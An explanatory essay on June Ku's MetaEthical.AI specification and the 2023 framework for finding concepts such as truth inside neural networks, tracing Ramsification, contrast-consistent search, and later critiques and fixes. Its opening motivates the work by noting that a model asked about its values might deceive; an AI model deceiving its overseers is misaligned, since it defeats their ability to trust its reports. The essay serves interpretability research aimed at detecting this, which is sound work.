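# June Ku's MetaEthical.AI and the search for concepts inside neural networks

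## June Ku's two projects and the stated link between them

MetaEthical.AI is a formal specification of an ethical goal for artificial intelligence. June Ku, who has a background in academic philosophy and programming, published it in 2019 as program code with commentary. An AI that followed the specification would pursue what humans would value if they decided better by their own standards. To find that out, it would first have to identify a person's beliefs, preferences and way of making decisions from a purely physical description of their brain. In early 2023, Ku also collaborated on a framework for finding concepts inside neural networks, the trained systems behind today's AI models. Kaarel Hänni wrote up that framework in *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape* (2023) and noted in a footnote that the framework closely resembles one part of MetaEthical.AI.

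Both projects start from the same difficulty. Even a complete record of a system's inner workings, such as the state of every neuron in a brain or every number a network computes while processing a sentence, would not have any entries labeled as beliefs or desires. The usual method in machine learning would be to collect examples with known answers and train a detector on them, but this requires already having the knowledge the detector is meant to provide. In Hänni's hypothetical example, an AI model assigns a utility to every outcome, but nobody can supply the training examples without knowing which utilities it assigns. Asking the system isn't reliable either, since people can be wrong about their own values and a model might deceive.

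### MetaEthical.AI, 2019 to 2021

Ku introduced her project in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019). Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Metasemantics is the study of what gives a thought or a word its meaning. Ku worked on these questions because human values have much hidden complexity, and an AI that missed even one dimension of them could do great harm. She thought it more promising to define how to find out what people value, in terms precise enough for a computer, than to write down the right ethical principles directly.

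Ku's definition assumes unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. She summarizes the project as "AIXI for Friendliness". AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run, and "friendliness" is an older word for AI that is safe and good for people. In the syntax stage, the AI uses the causal model to find a *decision algorithm* for each brain, a formal description in terms of credences (degrees of belief), preferences and decisions. It picks the one that best fits the brain's causal processes and makes the most sense of them. In the semantics stage, it works out what the states in that description are about. After both stages, it turns to the values each person would reach by deciding better.

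Ku wrote all this in setlX, a little-known programming language based on set theory, and she apologised for putting solving the problem ahead of explaining the solution. One reader expected the code to contain functions that nobody knows how to carry out. Ku asked for an example and said the only uncomputable piece she knew of was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. She thought a finite approximation could replace it. Around 42% of the procedures had automated tests by then, mostly the easier ones, because code meant for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on an ordinary one. The code is therefore a precise, partly tested definition that nobody could run on an actual brain. Ku also described it as a scaffold in which a reader who rejected one of its philosophical theories might be able to substitute another.

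*New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019) gave the first levels of a more readable outline, ahead of a session with the university's working group on AI and philosophy on 4 December. In April 2021 Ku posted *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, which focused on the intuitions behind the project. A reader suggested that an AI might do better to infer human preferences from all sorts of data about people than to read them from the brain. Ku replied that a scaled-down version might well do this in practice, but would still need an accurate concept of what its guesses were supposed to approximate. She aimed to supply that concept. This is the best defence of the unrealistic assumptions, though it leaves others to work out how to do the approximation.

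### Ku's part in the 2023 framework

The later work grew out of *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), a paper by Burns, Ye and colleagues on language models, the networks that process and generate text. The paper proposed a way to find a quantity that tracks whether a sentence is true, using only a model's internal numbers. That winter, four participants in SERI MATS, a research training programme, set out to extend the paper under the researcher John Wentworth. Hänni was the theorist, Walter Laurito and Kay Kozaronek ran the experiments, and Georgios Kaklamanos wrote up the results.

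Ku first appears in the acknowledgments of *Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"*, a request for comments that Hänni, Laurito and two colleagues published before the framework itself. They thank Ku and seven other people for ideas and feedback, and later add that one idea "should probably be mostly attributed to June Ku". This note comes straight after a proposal to require more kinds of consistency from any candidate for the model's notion of truth, such as obedience to Bayes' rule, the probability rule for revising a belief given evidence, so that proposal is presumably the idea they meant. In the same post, they already compare the general method to "ramsification" and say that Hänni is writing a separate piece to explain it.

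Ku's role had changed by the time that piece came out, on 23 February 2023. Hänni wrote it "on behalf of a team" made up of the original four, Ku, and Alex Mennen. In the acknowledgments, however, he describes the four as a team called NotodAI Research and Ku and Mennen as its research collaborators, and he thanks the two of them for "a large fraction of the ideas". He doesn't say which ideas came from whom, so this credit doesn't establish that any particular part of the framework is Ku's. He also credits conversations with Alexandre Variengien with greatly expanding his sense of which concepts one could search for and motivating much of the work.

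The piece was a proposal. Hänni called it an interim report, and the team had run none of the new experiments it suggested.

### Functionalism and Ramsification

Both projects rest on *functionalism*, the view that what makes something a belief, a desire or a pain is the role it plays in the system it belongs to, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately simple theory of pain. Bodily injury tends to cause pain. Pain tends to produce anxiety, a belief that the body has come to some harm, and a desire for the pain to stop. It also tends to produce wincing or moaning, unless a stronger desire gets in the way. If a certain kind of nerve activity plays this role in humans, then pain in humans consists of that activity. A Martian made of silicon could also be in pain if some state of its silicon played the same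 role.

Ku places herself in this tradition. In the discussion of her 2021 talk, she suspected a reader of thinking that beliefs and desires are not real because only microscopic physical states exist. She replied that she is "a functionalist or reductionist", and that when physical states play the right role, they count as real beliefs or desires. To define that role, she combines ideas from two philosophers. She takes an account of when a physical system implements a computation from David Chalmers, and the "intentional stance", the practice of explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, from Daniel Dennett.

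A functional definition has an obvious weakness, which is that it seems to go in a circle. The theory of pain mentions belief, desire and anxiety, and a theory of any of those would have to mention other mental states in turn. David Lewis showed in 1972 how to break the circle, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's. One joins all the sentences of the theory into a single long sentence, replaces each mental term with a variable, and asserts that something answers to each variable. For the theory of pain the result is roughly:

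∃x ∃y ∃z ∃w (bodily injury tends to cause x, and x tends to produce y, z and w, and x tends to produce wincing or moaning)

In words, there are four states, x, y, z and w, that stand in these relations to injury, to behaviour and to one another. The sentence contains no mental vocabulary. A creature is in pain when it is in whatever state fills the place of x, and the states that fill the other places are its belief, desire and anxiety. The method defines all the mental states "all at once", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Functionalists add that only one set of states may fit within any one individual.

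This procedure is called *Ramsification*, and it works for theories of any kind. Hänni explains it with a toy theory of physics: "Electrons have charge. Things with charge tickle you. Electrons cause lightning." Suppose that nobody yet knows what "electron" and "charge" mean, but everybody understands tickling and lightning. To Ramsify the theory, we try out meanings for the two unknown words and keep the pair that makes the theory as true as possible. Hänni defines this as the pair for which the sentences are wrong in the smallest fraction of cases.

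Hänni's version tolerates a few errors, which only lower the score of the best candidate. Under the strict version, a theory with a single false sentence may define nothing, because no set of things satisfies the whole theory. This tolerance matters a good deal for brains and neural networks, since no real system is likely to be perfectly consistent in what it believes or wants.

### Two worries and a proposed remedy

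Hänni raises two worries about the method as it stands. First, he asks where the candidate meanings should come from, since the method can't pick the best one until someone specifies the options. He finds it unclear even what language to state them in. Second, he suspects that some convoluted meaning will always fit the story very well without being the intended concept. This can easily happen in the toy theory. Suppose "electron" and "charged" apply to nothing. If the three sentences are generalisations about all electrons and all charged things, no case can count against them, so this useless interpretation fits the story perfectly.

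His remedy for both is to take the candidates from a neural network trained on some task, which has had to develop useful ways of representing its subject matter. Restricting the search to those representations gives a definite place to look and some reason to expect that many of them are sensible abstractions rather than contrived logical constructions.

*Activations* are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. A *probe* is a small function that researchers fit to those activations to read out some quantity, for instance whether a picture contains a dog's snout. They usually fit it using labeled examples, such as pictures already sorted by whether they contain a snout. Hänni proposes instead to write down the relations a concept must satisfy, then look for a quantity in the activations that satisfies them. Burns and colleagues had done this for truth, using little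 more than the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false.

The remedy changes what the search can find. Lewis's method, applied to a mind, picks out the mental states themselves, because they are in the creature. A network's activations contain no electrons of the relevant sort, so one can hope to find only the network's *representation* of electrons. Hänni concedes this in a footnote. He thinks it does little harm, since anyone who can tell whether a model represents something as having charge can generally work out whether it does have charge. That is reasonable if the model represents physics accurately, and much less so if it doesn't. Because the framework looks for representations, it can also be used to search for concepts unrelated to minds, such as the direction of gravity in a photograph. Using it to search for the model's own beliefs or preferences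 raises the same question Ku had asked about brains.

Hänni's proposed remedy only partly addresses the worry about contrived meanings. A trained network may well contain several quantities that fit a short list of relations, and Hänni himself qualified the proposal with "perhaps".

### What the footnotes say about MetaEthical.AI

Two footnotes to the 2023 post connect the framework with Ku's earlier work. In the one on the word "Ramsification", Hänni writes that he learned of the method from a talk by Ku, and that hers is the only presentation he knows of "which allows for error". So Ku was his source for both the central philosophical idea and the tolerance of mistakes that makes it usable on real systems. He doesn't claim that she was the first to relax the strict version of the method.

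The other footnote, at the end of the discussion of Ramsification and truth, contains the only direct comparison of the two projects. Hänni writes that the approach is "very similar to the syntactic part" of MetaEthical.AI, except that it applies to models what Ku had applied to brains. The syntactic part is the stage at which Ku's AI picks out a decision algorithm in the brain, so the comparison leaves out her accounts of what mental states refer to and of the values people would reach by deciding better. Hänni doesn't say that the team derived its framework from MetaEthical.AI or that the framework carries out part of Ku's programme.

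Hänni wrote both footnotes, and the one about the talk is in the first person singular. He was writing for a team that included Ku, so she may well have read and approved the comparison, but the post contains no confirmation of this. Her own posts on MetaEthical.AI predate the joint work. The last is from April 2021, more than a year before Burns and colleagues published the paper that the joint work was meant to extend. Ku's profile on the forum lists the 2023 post among her own. A search found no later statement by her on how the two projects are related.

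## How MetaEthical.AI identifies the decision algorithm in a brain

The syntactic stage starts from a physical description of one brain and searches the decision algorithms that the brain might be running for the one that scores best. Each candidate algorithm comes with an *implementation function*, which translates physical states of the brain into states of the algorithm, such as holding a certain credence or making a certain decision. Without this function, nothing would connect the algorithm to this particular brain. The stage outputs the best pair of algorithm and implementation function.

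### The input

Ku's procedure takes a *causal Markov model* of each brain as input. In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, she describes this as a convenient model for generating a causal model, a notion she takes directly from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) formally defines a causal model as a set of variables, the values each variable can take, and a set of equations. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, while each endogenous variable has an equation that fixes its value. The model is useful for questions about causes because we can modify its equations. Suppose neuron C fires whenever neurons A and B both fire. To work out what would happen if a surgeon silenced A, we replace A's equation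 with "A never fires" and recalculate everything else. A recording of the three neurons might not help, because A may never have been silent while B was firing.

A system is conventionally called "Markov" if what it does next depends only on its present state. For a brain, the important part is the rule that leads from each brain state to the next, which Ku calls the causal transition function.

Ku imagined that an oracle would supply these models, though she thought that whole brain emulations, detailed simulations of particular people's brains, would probably work too. The search therefore begins after much hard science is done. Her code takes the model of the world and the models of the brains as separate inputs, so someone or something has already worked out which parts of the world are brains. She also assumed that the world model's ontology, the things and events it describes, is already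 settled.

### The matching condition

Let T be the brain's transition rule, D the transition rule of a candidate algorithm, and f the implementation function. In its simplest form, the condition is that for every brain state b:

f(T(b)) = D(f(b))

On the left, we run the brain for one step and then translate the result. On the right, we translate the brain's state first and then run the algorithm for one step. Ku requires that both always give the same result. If they do, the algorithm accurately describes the brain at a higher level, and anyone who knew the translation could predict the person's next decision without tracking individual neurons.

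The idea comes from David Chalmers's *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993), which holds that a physical system implements a computation when the system's causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Chalmers was responding to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had argued in 1988 that every ordinary object, even a rock, implements every finite-state automaton, a simple abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states. If Putnam was right, Ku's project would fail too, because a brain would implement every such algorithm at once, and we would learn nothing about the person by finding one there.

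A machine that alternates between two states, P and Q, illustrates Putnam's argument. A rock's exact physical state never repeats between 12:00 and 12:07, so we can label all the states it passes through in the first minute P, those in the second Q, those in the third P, and so on. With these labels, the rock goes through the sequence PQPQPQP, just as the machine would.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that these labels capture only what the rock happened to do on one occasion. In a real implementation, being in state P must reliably lead to Q, however the system came to be in P. Every other transition in the machine's specification also needs a physical counterpart, including transitions that never occur. Chalmers then showed that even this is too easy to satisfy, because any object that contains a clock and a dial (a part that stays at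 whatever setting it is given) implements every automaton that takes no input.

Chalmers's fuller account uses machines whose states have several components, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the physical system. This makes accidental matches extremely unlikely. For a machine with 1,000 components and ten possible values for each, he puts the chance that an arbitrary set of states would fit at less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000).

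Ku's procedure also depends on how a brain would respond to inputs it never receives. Ku wrote that it looks at a brain's responses to all possible inputs, which is why it needs a causal model of the brain rather than a recording, however long.

### A three-bit illustration

This invented example is far simpler than anything Ku had in mind. A device has a light sensor, a memory and a motor, each either on or off. At every step, the memory copies the sensor's previous state, the motor copies the memory's previous state, and the sensor takes a new reading from outside. Both routes in the equation receive the same new reading.

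One natural interpretation, the *direct* reading, treats the sensor as the device's evidence, the memory as its belief about whether it is light, and the motor as its decision to go or stay. On this reading, the algorithm believes whatever its evidence indicated, prefers to go when it is light and stay when it is dark, and acts on that preference.

The *swapped* reading keeps the same algorithm but looks for the belief in the motor and the decision in the memory.

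An *inverted* reading assigns the belief and the preference to the right parts of the device but reverses their content. On this reading, when the memory is on, the device believes it is dark, which is the opposite of what its evidence indicated. The device also prefers to go when it is dark and to stay when it is light.

Suppose the sensor is on, the memory and motor are both off, and the next reading is dark. After one step the sensor is off, the memory is on and the motor is still off. The two routes then give these results:

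| Reading | Translate, then run the algorithm | Run the device, then translate | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Senses dark, believes light, stays | Senses dark, believes light, stays | Yes |
| Swapped | Senses dark, believes light, stays | Senses dark, believes dark, goes | No |
| Inverted | Senses dark, believes dark, stays | Senses dark, believes dark, stays | Yes |

The direct and inverted readings also match in the other 15 combinations of starting state and new light reading. The swapped reading fails here, but if the light had been on all day, all three bits would have stayed on at every step, and the swapped reading would have fit the device's whole history. We can reject it only because the model also covers what the device would do if the light changed.

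### Choosing between algorithms that match

The matching condition can establish that a brain runs a certain algorithm, but a brain will run many. Chalmers accepts that there is no canonical mapping from a physical object to "the" computation it performs. The computer on his desk, for example, was implementing a text editor, a clock program and parts of each. For his purposes, it was enough that most systems don't implement most computations. Ku needs a single answer because her AI is supposed to act on the preferences it finds. She defines a brain's decision algorithm as the one that best satisfies a list of requirements, including the matching condition.

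Ku needs her other requirements to exclude two useless algorithms. The first is a copy of the brain, in which every brain state counts as its own decision state and the algorithm's rule is the brain's rule. The equation holds automatically for this copy, but we learn nothing from it about what the person believes or wants. Ku's *compression* requirement excludes it by calling for an algorithm that greatly compresses the brain's transition function. A good account in terms of beliefs and preferences should be much shorter than an account of every neuron.

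The other useless algorithm has only one state. If every brain state translates into that state, the equation again holds automatically, and the description is as short as possible. Chalmers himself notes that every physical system implements a one-state machine. Ku responds by requiring *ambition*, meaning that the algorithm should explain as much as possible. Ambition and compression conflict, and useful descriptions strike a balance between them.

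*Probabilistic coherence* counts against an interpretation on which someone is 70% sure that it will rain and 60% sure that it won't, because those credences should add up to 100%. Ku also asks for the credences to cohere with the causal models that the algorithm represents, meaning the person's own picture of what causes what. Someone who is 50% sure that there is a fire next door, and thinks that a fire there would produce smoke nine times out of ten, should be at least 45% sure that there is smoke. An interpretation that gives them a credence of 10% is a poor one, unless no better interpretation fits the brain.

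The remaining requirement is *instrumental rationality*, which roughly means choosing what serves one's preferences given one's beliefs. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella on a wet morning. One interpretation is that she wants to stay dry and believes the umbrella will help. Another is that she wants to get soaked and takes the umbrella even though she believes it will keep her dry. The second interpretation scores worse because it has her acting against her own preferences.

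Ku applies this requirement at two levels. A first-order utility function ranks the things a person might bring about by acting. A higher-order one governs decisions about what to value or how to decide, such as a smoker's decision to try to stop wanting cigarettes. An interpretation should make sense of both kinds of decision. Ku's later account of idealised values depends on the higher-order functions. Her specification sets out how the AI should identify these functions in a person, but is officially neutral about their content.

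The requirements of coherence and instrumental rationality draw on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Chalmers's condition applies equally to all computations, whether they run a clock or a mind. Following Dennett, Ku prefers computations under which the system is a sensible agent, and she calls this preference *charity*. She can still treat people as imperfectly rational, because she looks for the algorithm that best satisfies the requirements. If every algorithm that fits a particular brain makes some bad decisions, the one she selects will too.

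It is less clear how the requirements trade off. Ambition favours an algorithm that explains a sneeze, for example, as a decision, but that algorithm might need a peculiar preference for sneezing, which would make it longer. An algorithm that leaves the sneeze out is simpler but explains less of the brain. Ku's summary gives no weights for the requirements, and different weights could easily produce different preferences for the same person.

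A reader of Ku's 2021 talk raised a more basic doubt about the appeal to good explanations. Someone with perfect knowledge of a brain and unlimited computing power could predict everything from physics without using beliefs or desires, so it is unclear for whom an explanation in those terms would be better. Compression partly answers this, because a description's length doesn't depend on whether anyone needs it. But treating brevity, coherence and rationality as the marks of a person's real beliefs is a further choice. Ku makes that choice as a functionalist, and someone who rejects functionalism could accept the mathematics without making it.

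### Does anything rule out the inverted reading?

The inverted reading of the three-bit device is a harder test for these requirements than the two useless algorithms. It matches the device perfectly. It explains all three bits, so ambition doesn't count against it. It is also instrumentally rational, because the device always does what it prefers given what it believes. Compression might slightly favor the direct reading, since the inverted algorithm needs an extra "opposite" in its rule for forming beliefs, but a difference that small could disappear if we wrote the algorithms in another language.

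Coherence looks more promising, but Ku asks for coherence with the causal models the algorithm represents, so the result depends on what the device represents as turning its sensor on. On the inverted reading, the device senses light and becomes certain that it is dark. That would be incoherent for an agent who thought light turned the sensor on, but correct for one who thought darkness did. The device has only three bits, which are too few to represent either belief about the sensor.

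A human brain has far more structure, which helps rule out some wrong interpretations. Suppose the correct interpretation makes someone 60% sure of rain and 30% sure of rain with wind. If we subtract each credence from 100%, they become 40% sure of rain and 70% sure of rain with wind, which breaks the laws of probability because rain with wind can't be likelier than rain. But the calculations still work if we instead replace "rain" with "dry weather" throughout, so that the person is 60% sure of dry weather and 30% sure of dry weather with wind, and reverse their preferences about rain to match. To reject this interpretation, we have to establish that the belief is about rain, and Ku leaves the question of what beliefs are about to the semantic stage.

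The public outline doesn't settle whether the syntactic stage alone could tell the direct and inverted readings apart. Ku has written that we need a compelling reason to interpret someone as nearly always speaking falsely if we could instead interpret them as often speaking the truth. That principle would favour the direct reading, because on the inverted reading the device's belief about the light it last sensed is always false. But Ku was discussing consciousness, not this method, and truth isn't one of her requirements for a decision algorithm.

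### Could anyone carry out the search?

The reader who expected Ku's code to call for computations that nobody can perform was thinking partly of this stage, and pointed to the line in the main function that associates each brain with the decision algorithm it implements. The objection is fair, because doing what that line describes would ordinarily take scientists generations of research.

Ku's reply that only Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable relies on the distinction between a task no computer could ever finish and one that would merely take an absurdly long time. Kolmogorov complexity presumably enters through the compression requirement. No general method can find the shortest program for every output, because some shorter candidates run forever and there is no general way to tell which ones. One could approximate it by running every candidate program for a fixed number of steps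 and keeping the shortest that finishes with the right output. The result may be too high but never too low. This approach is mathematically sound, but a rough approximation could pick the wrong interpretation when two score almost equally.

Ku thought everything else should be computable, but conceded that "its complexity may be super-duper exponentially exponential". The three-bit device has eight possible states, and if the algorithm also has eight, there are 8^8, or 16,777,216, possible translations between them. An ordinary computer can check them all. With ten bits on each side, the number of translations has 3,083 digits, and a human brain has tens of billions of neurons. Nobody will ever complete this search by checking translations one at a time, so Ku's reply works only if the code is treated as a definition.

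The same scale limits how far Ku could check her own work. Early on, she often found that a component she had expected to define easily needed more philosophy first. Later she found only technical gaps, and eventually none. Her automated tests then uncovered more bugs, mostly minor. Most of the procedures remained untested, and she expected them to contain many more bugs of the same kind. Such tests can show that a procedure computes what Ku intended, but no test on a small artificial case could show whether the best-scoring algorithm for a real brain would contain that person's actual beliefs and preferences.

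## How the 2023 framework searches a neural network for concepts

Ku's search compares whole decision algorithms and needs a causal model of a brain, and nobody has such a model. The 2023 framework looks for only one concept, or a few related ones, inside a network whose activations researchers can already record, and an ordinary computer can run the search.

### Concepts, features and relations

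Hänni represents a concept as a function from inputs to values. For example, the concept "contains a dog's snout" takes a picture and returns 1 or 0, and the concept of truth takes a sentence and returns a number between 0 and 1.

The candidates in the search are *features*, quantities that a simple function can read off the network's activations. Ideally, researchers would start from a complete list of the features that the network itself uses, but Hänni had no way to produce one. In practice, they search a family of formulas such as:

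f(x) = σ(a + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + bₙzₙ)

Here z₁ to zₙ are the activations that the input x produces, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Every choice of a and the b's gives a different candidate. Many of these candidates don't correspond to anything the network uses, so the practical version loses some of the protection against contrived meanings that motivated searching inside a network.

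The next step is to write down relations that the concept must satisfy and turn each one into a *loss term*, a penalty that grows as a feature departs from the relation. In one of Hänni's examples, a network predicts how physical systems develop. To check whether it has learned about a conserved quantity such as energy, we would look for a feature that keeps the same value as a system develops. The loss term could be (f(earlier state) − f(later state))², added up over many systems. A feature that always returned 0.7 would also satisfy this relation, so a second term has to favour features that vary between unrelated systems.

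The total loss is a weighted sum:

L = Σ λp Lp

Each p is a relation, Lp is its loss term, and λp is a weight that the researchers choose. The computer starts with random values for a and the b's and repeatedly adjusts them to lower L. Researchers looking for several concepts at once give each its own feature and write relations between them, much as a Ramsified theory defines all its terms together.

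Finally, Hänni recommends checking whether anything else satisfies the relations at least as naturally as the intended concept and, if so, adding a relation to exclude it. The energy example needs this check because momentum also stays constant, as does any weighted sum of energy and momentum. Hänni wondered whether the search would return such sums.

### Few relations instead of many labels

A labelled example also counts as a relation in this framework. It requires f(x) = y for a single input x, where y is the known answer. A probe trained on 1,000 labelled examples therefore has to satisfy 1,000 relations. The search for truth uses two relations but applies them to many pairs of statements.

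Hänni prefers the short list partly because labels bring in assumptions about how the network works internally. If people label sentences according to their own beliefs, the probe may find the network's representation of human opinion. He also argues that a few relations take few bits to state, so if they are enough to pick out a concept, the network must represent that concept very naturally. A probe that needs thousands of labels might recover something from the activations that plays little part in the network's computation.

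A search that uses too many relations may look for something that isn't in the network, and one that uses too few may match something other than the intended concept. The argument about information helps only if the short list of relations picks out the intended concept, which has to be tested by experiment.

### The relations for truth

Burns and colleagues named their method *contrast-consistent search*, or CCS. For a statement Q and its negation ¬Q, the loss is:

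(1 − f(Q) − f(¬Q))² + min(f(Q), f(¬Q))²

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two values add up to 1, as coherent credences should. The second penalizes low confidence and is small only when at least one of the two values is close to 0. CCS weights the two terms equally and averages their sum over all the pairs.

| f(Q) | f(¬Q) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total loss |
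|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

CCS needs the confidence term because a feature that returned 0.5 for everything, as in the second row, would be perfectly consistent but carry no information. The confidence term wouldn't be enough by itself either, since a feature that always returned 0 would satisfy it.

Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 in the first row leaves the loss unchanged, so a falsehood detector scores as well as a truth detector. The inverted reading of the three-bit device poses the same problem. Burns and colleagues avoided it in their evaluation by scoring both directions and keeping the more accurate one. They also suggested that conjunctions could distinguish truth from falsehood without labels, because "A and B" is true only if both parts are true but false if either part is false.

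The values are not reliable credences either. A feature that returns 0.9 and 0.1 for a pair is as consistent as one that returns 0.6 and 0.4, but it gets a lower loss because it is more confident, however unsure the model is. Hänni noted that stretching the values in this way is compatible with the relations.

A more serious problem comes from how Burns and colleagues built their pairs. They added each answer to a question in turn, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A feature that returns 1 if the text ends in "Yes" and 0 if it ends in "No" has a loss of (1 − 1 − 0)² + 0² = 0 on every pair. This is the lowest possible loss, even though the feature doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

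CCS removes this feature by *normalising* the activations before the search. It averages the activations of all the texts that end in "Yes" and subtracts this average from each of them, then does the same for the texts that end in "No". An activation that is 1 for "Yes" texts and 0 for "No" texts becomes 0 everywhere, so no probe can use it. If half the questions have the answer "yes", an activation that is 1 for true texts and 0 for false ones has an average of 0.5 in both groups, and the subtraction leaves +0.5 for true texts and −0.5 for false ones. This preserves the information about truth, which would be lost if every question had the answer "yes", because the true texts would then be exactly the ones ending in "Yes".

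### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive, identifying the topic of a text and answering questions about a passage. They balanced the answers in each dataset and used up to 1,000 examples from each, 60% for the search and 40% for the test. They ran each search ten times and kept the result with the lowest loss.

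CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that made both answers equally frequent. A probe with access to the labels reached 83.7%. These averages exclude one model, T0, because its training included nine of the ten datasets.

One test used prompts that began with several wrongly answered questions, to encourage the models to keep answering wrongly. Only UnifiedQA was misled. Its accuracy under direct questioning fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result, from a single model, was some evidence that CCS could find information that a model's answers did not reflect.

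### Arbitrary features satisfy the relations

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that in principle any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS relations perfectly. The CCS paper had argued that few features other than truth were likely to have this kind of consistency.

Their construction starts with any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as whether the question mentions an animal. It then defines a probe f that returns h for the "Yes" version of the question and 1 − h for the "No" version. The two values always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both loss terms are zero. CCS averages f(Q) and 1 − f(¬Q) to get the probe's final answer to each question, which is therefore h. A set of 20 questions has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible assignments of answers, and each one has a probe with zero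 loss.

A second theorem covers probes that are less than perfect. Take any probe and choose whatever answers you like. Wherever the probe disagrees with your choice, replace both of its values for that question by 1 minus the value. The new probe gives your answers and has exactly the same loss. (This requires a small correction to the confidence term, which in the original formula rewards values near 0 but not values near 1.)

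The theorems prove that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that the simple formula CCS uses can express them, or that the search would find them if the formula could. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments.

In one experiment, the researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of their prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. They ran CCS 50 times on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, from different random starting points. Accuracy on whether the reviews were positive fell to 50%, no better than guessing, while many of the probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. A probe trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the model still encoded whether they were positive.

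CCS can find this feature because a network can represent combinations of simpler features. One such combination is 1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and 0 otherwise. It takes opposite values within each pair, as truth does, and the normalisation does not remove it. A plain banana detector would get a very high loss, because it would return the same value for both halves of a pair.

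Adding "Banana" to reviews is artificial, so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more realistic distraction, in which a character named Alice gave a random opinion of each review. Probes from CCS and the other label-free methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion. In an instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, the effect appeared only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues noted that the probes could have found a representation of Alice's belief, or just a record of whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

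### Normalising by cluster

Laurito and Hänni, two members of the 2023 team, later worked on a fix without Ku. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) proposed sorting the pairs into groups before normalising them.

They first average the activations of the two texts in each pair. This should cancel out anything that takes opposite values within pairs, including truth, and keep anything the two texts share, such as the word "Banana". A clustering algorithm then groups pairs with similar averages, ideally putting the banana pairs in one group and the shed pairs in another. Finally, they normalise each group separately. Among the banana pairs, the troublesome combination is 1 for every "positive" text and 0 for every "negative" one, so subtracting the averages removes it, just as it removed the "Yes" detector.

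On the random-word test with Mistral-7B, this raised the average accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77. It also raised the accuracy of a simpler method from 0.51 to 0.81. That method subtracts one activation record in each pair from the other and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. A probe trained with labels reached 0.94. With Alice's opinions in the prompts, CCS improved from 0.56 to 0.77, but the simpler method improved only from 0.68 to 0.69. Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's opinions interfered with ordinary CCS less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

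Clustering did not fix another weakness, the sensitivity of CCS to the character described in the prompt. When the prompt presented the answers as those of a careful professor, CCS reached 0.76 on a set of true and false claims, compared with 0.66 for a plain prompt. Clustering left both figures almost unchanged. If CCS had found the model's knowledge regardless of context, the change of prompt shouldn't have made such a difference. Laurito and colleagues accepted that their method could not separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it was simulating.

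### Results from 2025 and 2026

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, examined which part of CCS accounts for its accuracy. They ran it on nine datasets with Llama-2-7b, another small model. Average accuracy ranged from 100% on comparisons and 99% on statements about cities to 59% and 54% on two harder reasoning datasets. They then removed each loss term in turn, on five datasets where CCS had done well. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% without the consistency term, but fell to between 60% and 70% without the confidence term.

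This is a problem for the idea behind the framework, because only the consistency term expresses the logic of negation. Schouten and Bloem explain that the confidence term pushes the search towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. The pairs are built to differ mainly in truth, so such a direction is often the right one. The design of the pairs still matters, but the equation that relates a statement to its negation contributes much less than the motivation for CCS suggests.

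Their version of the method replaces the repeated random searches with a direct calculation, which ranks directions by how strongly they take opposite values within pairs. It was about as accurate as CCS, and the ranking can show when a dataset contains more than one candidate direction. On COPA, a dataset in which the model chooses the more likely cause or effect of an event, the top direction tracked whether the answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time. The relations narrowed the search to a few directions, including one for truth, but identifying that one required labels.

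CCS has also fallen behind newer label-free methods. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a method that looks for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The new method scored 77% to CCS's 67% on school mathematics problems and 90.9% to 63% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Like CCS, it relies on relations between answers, but it works with the model's predictions and doesn't locate a feature in the activations.

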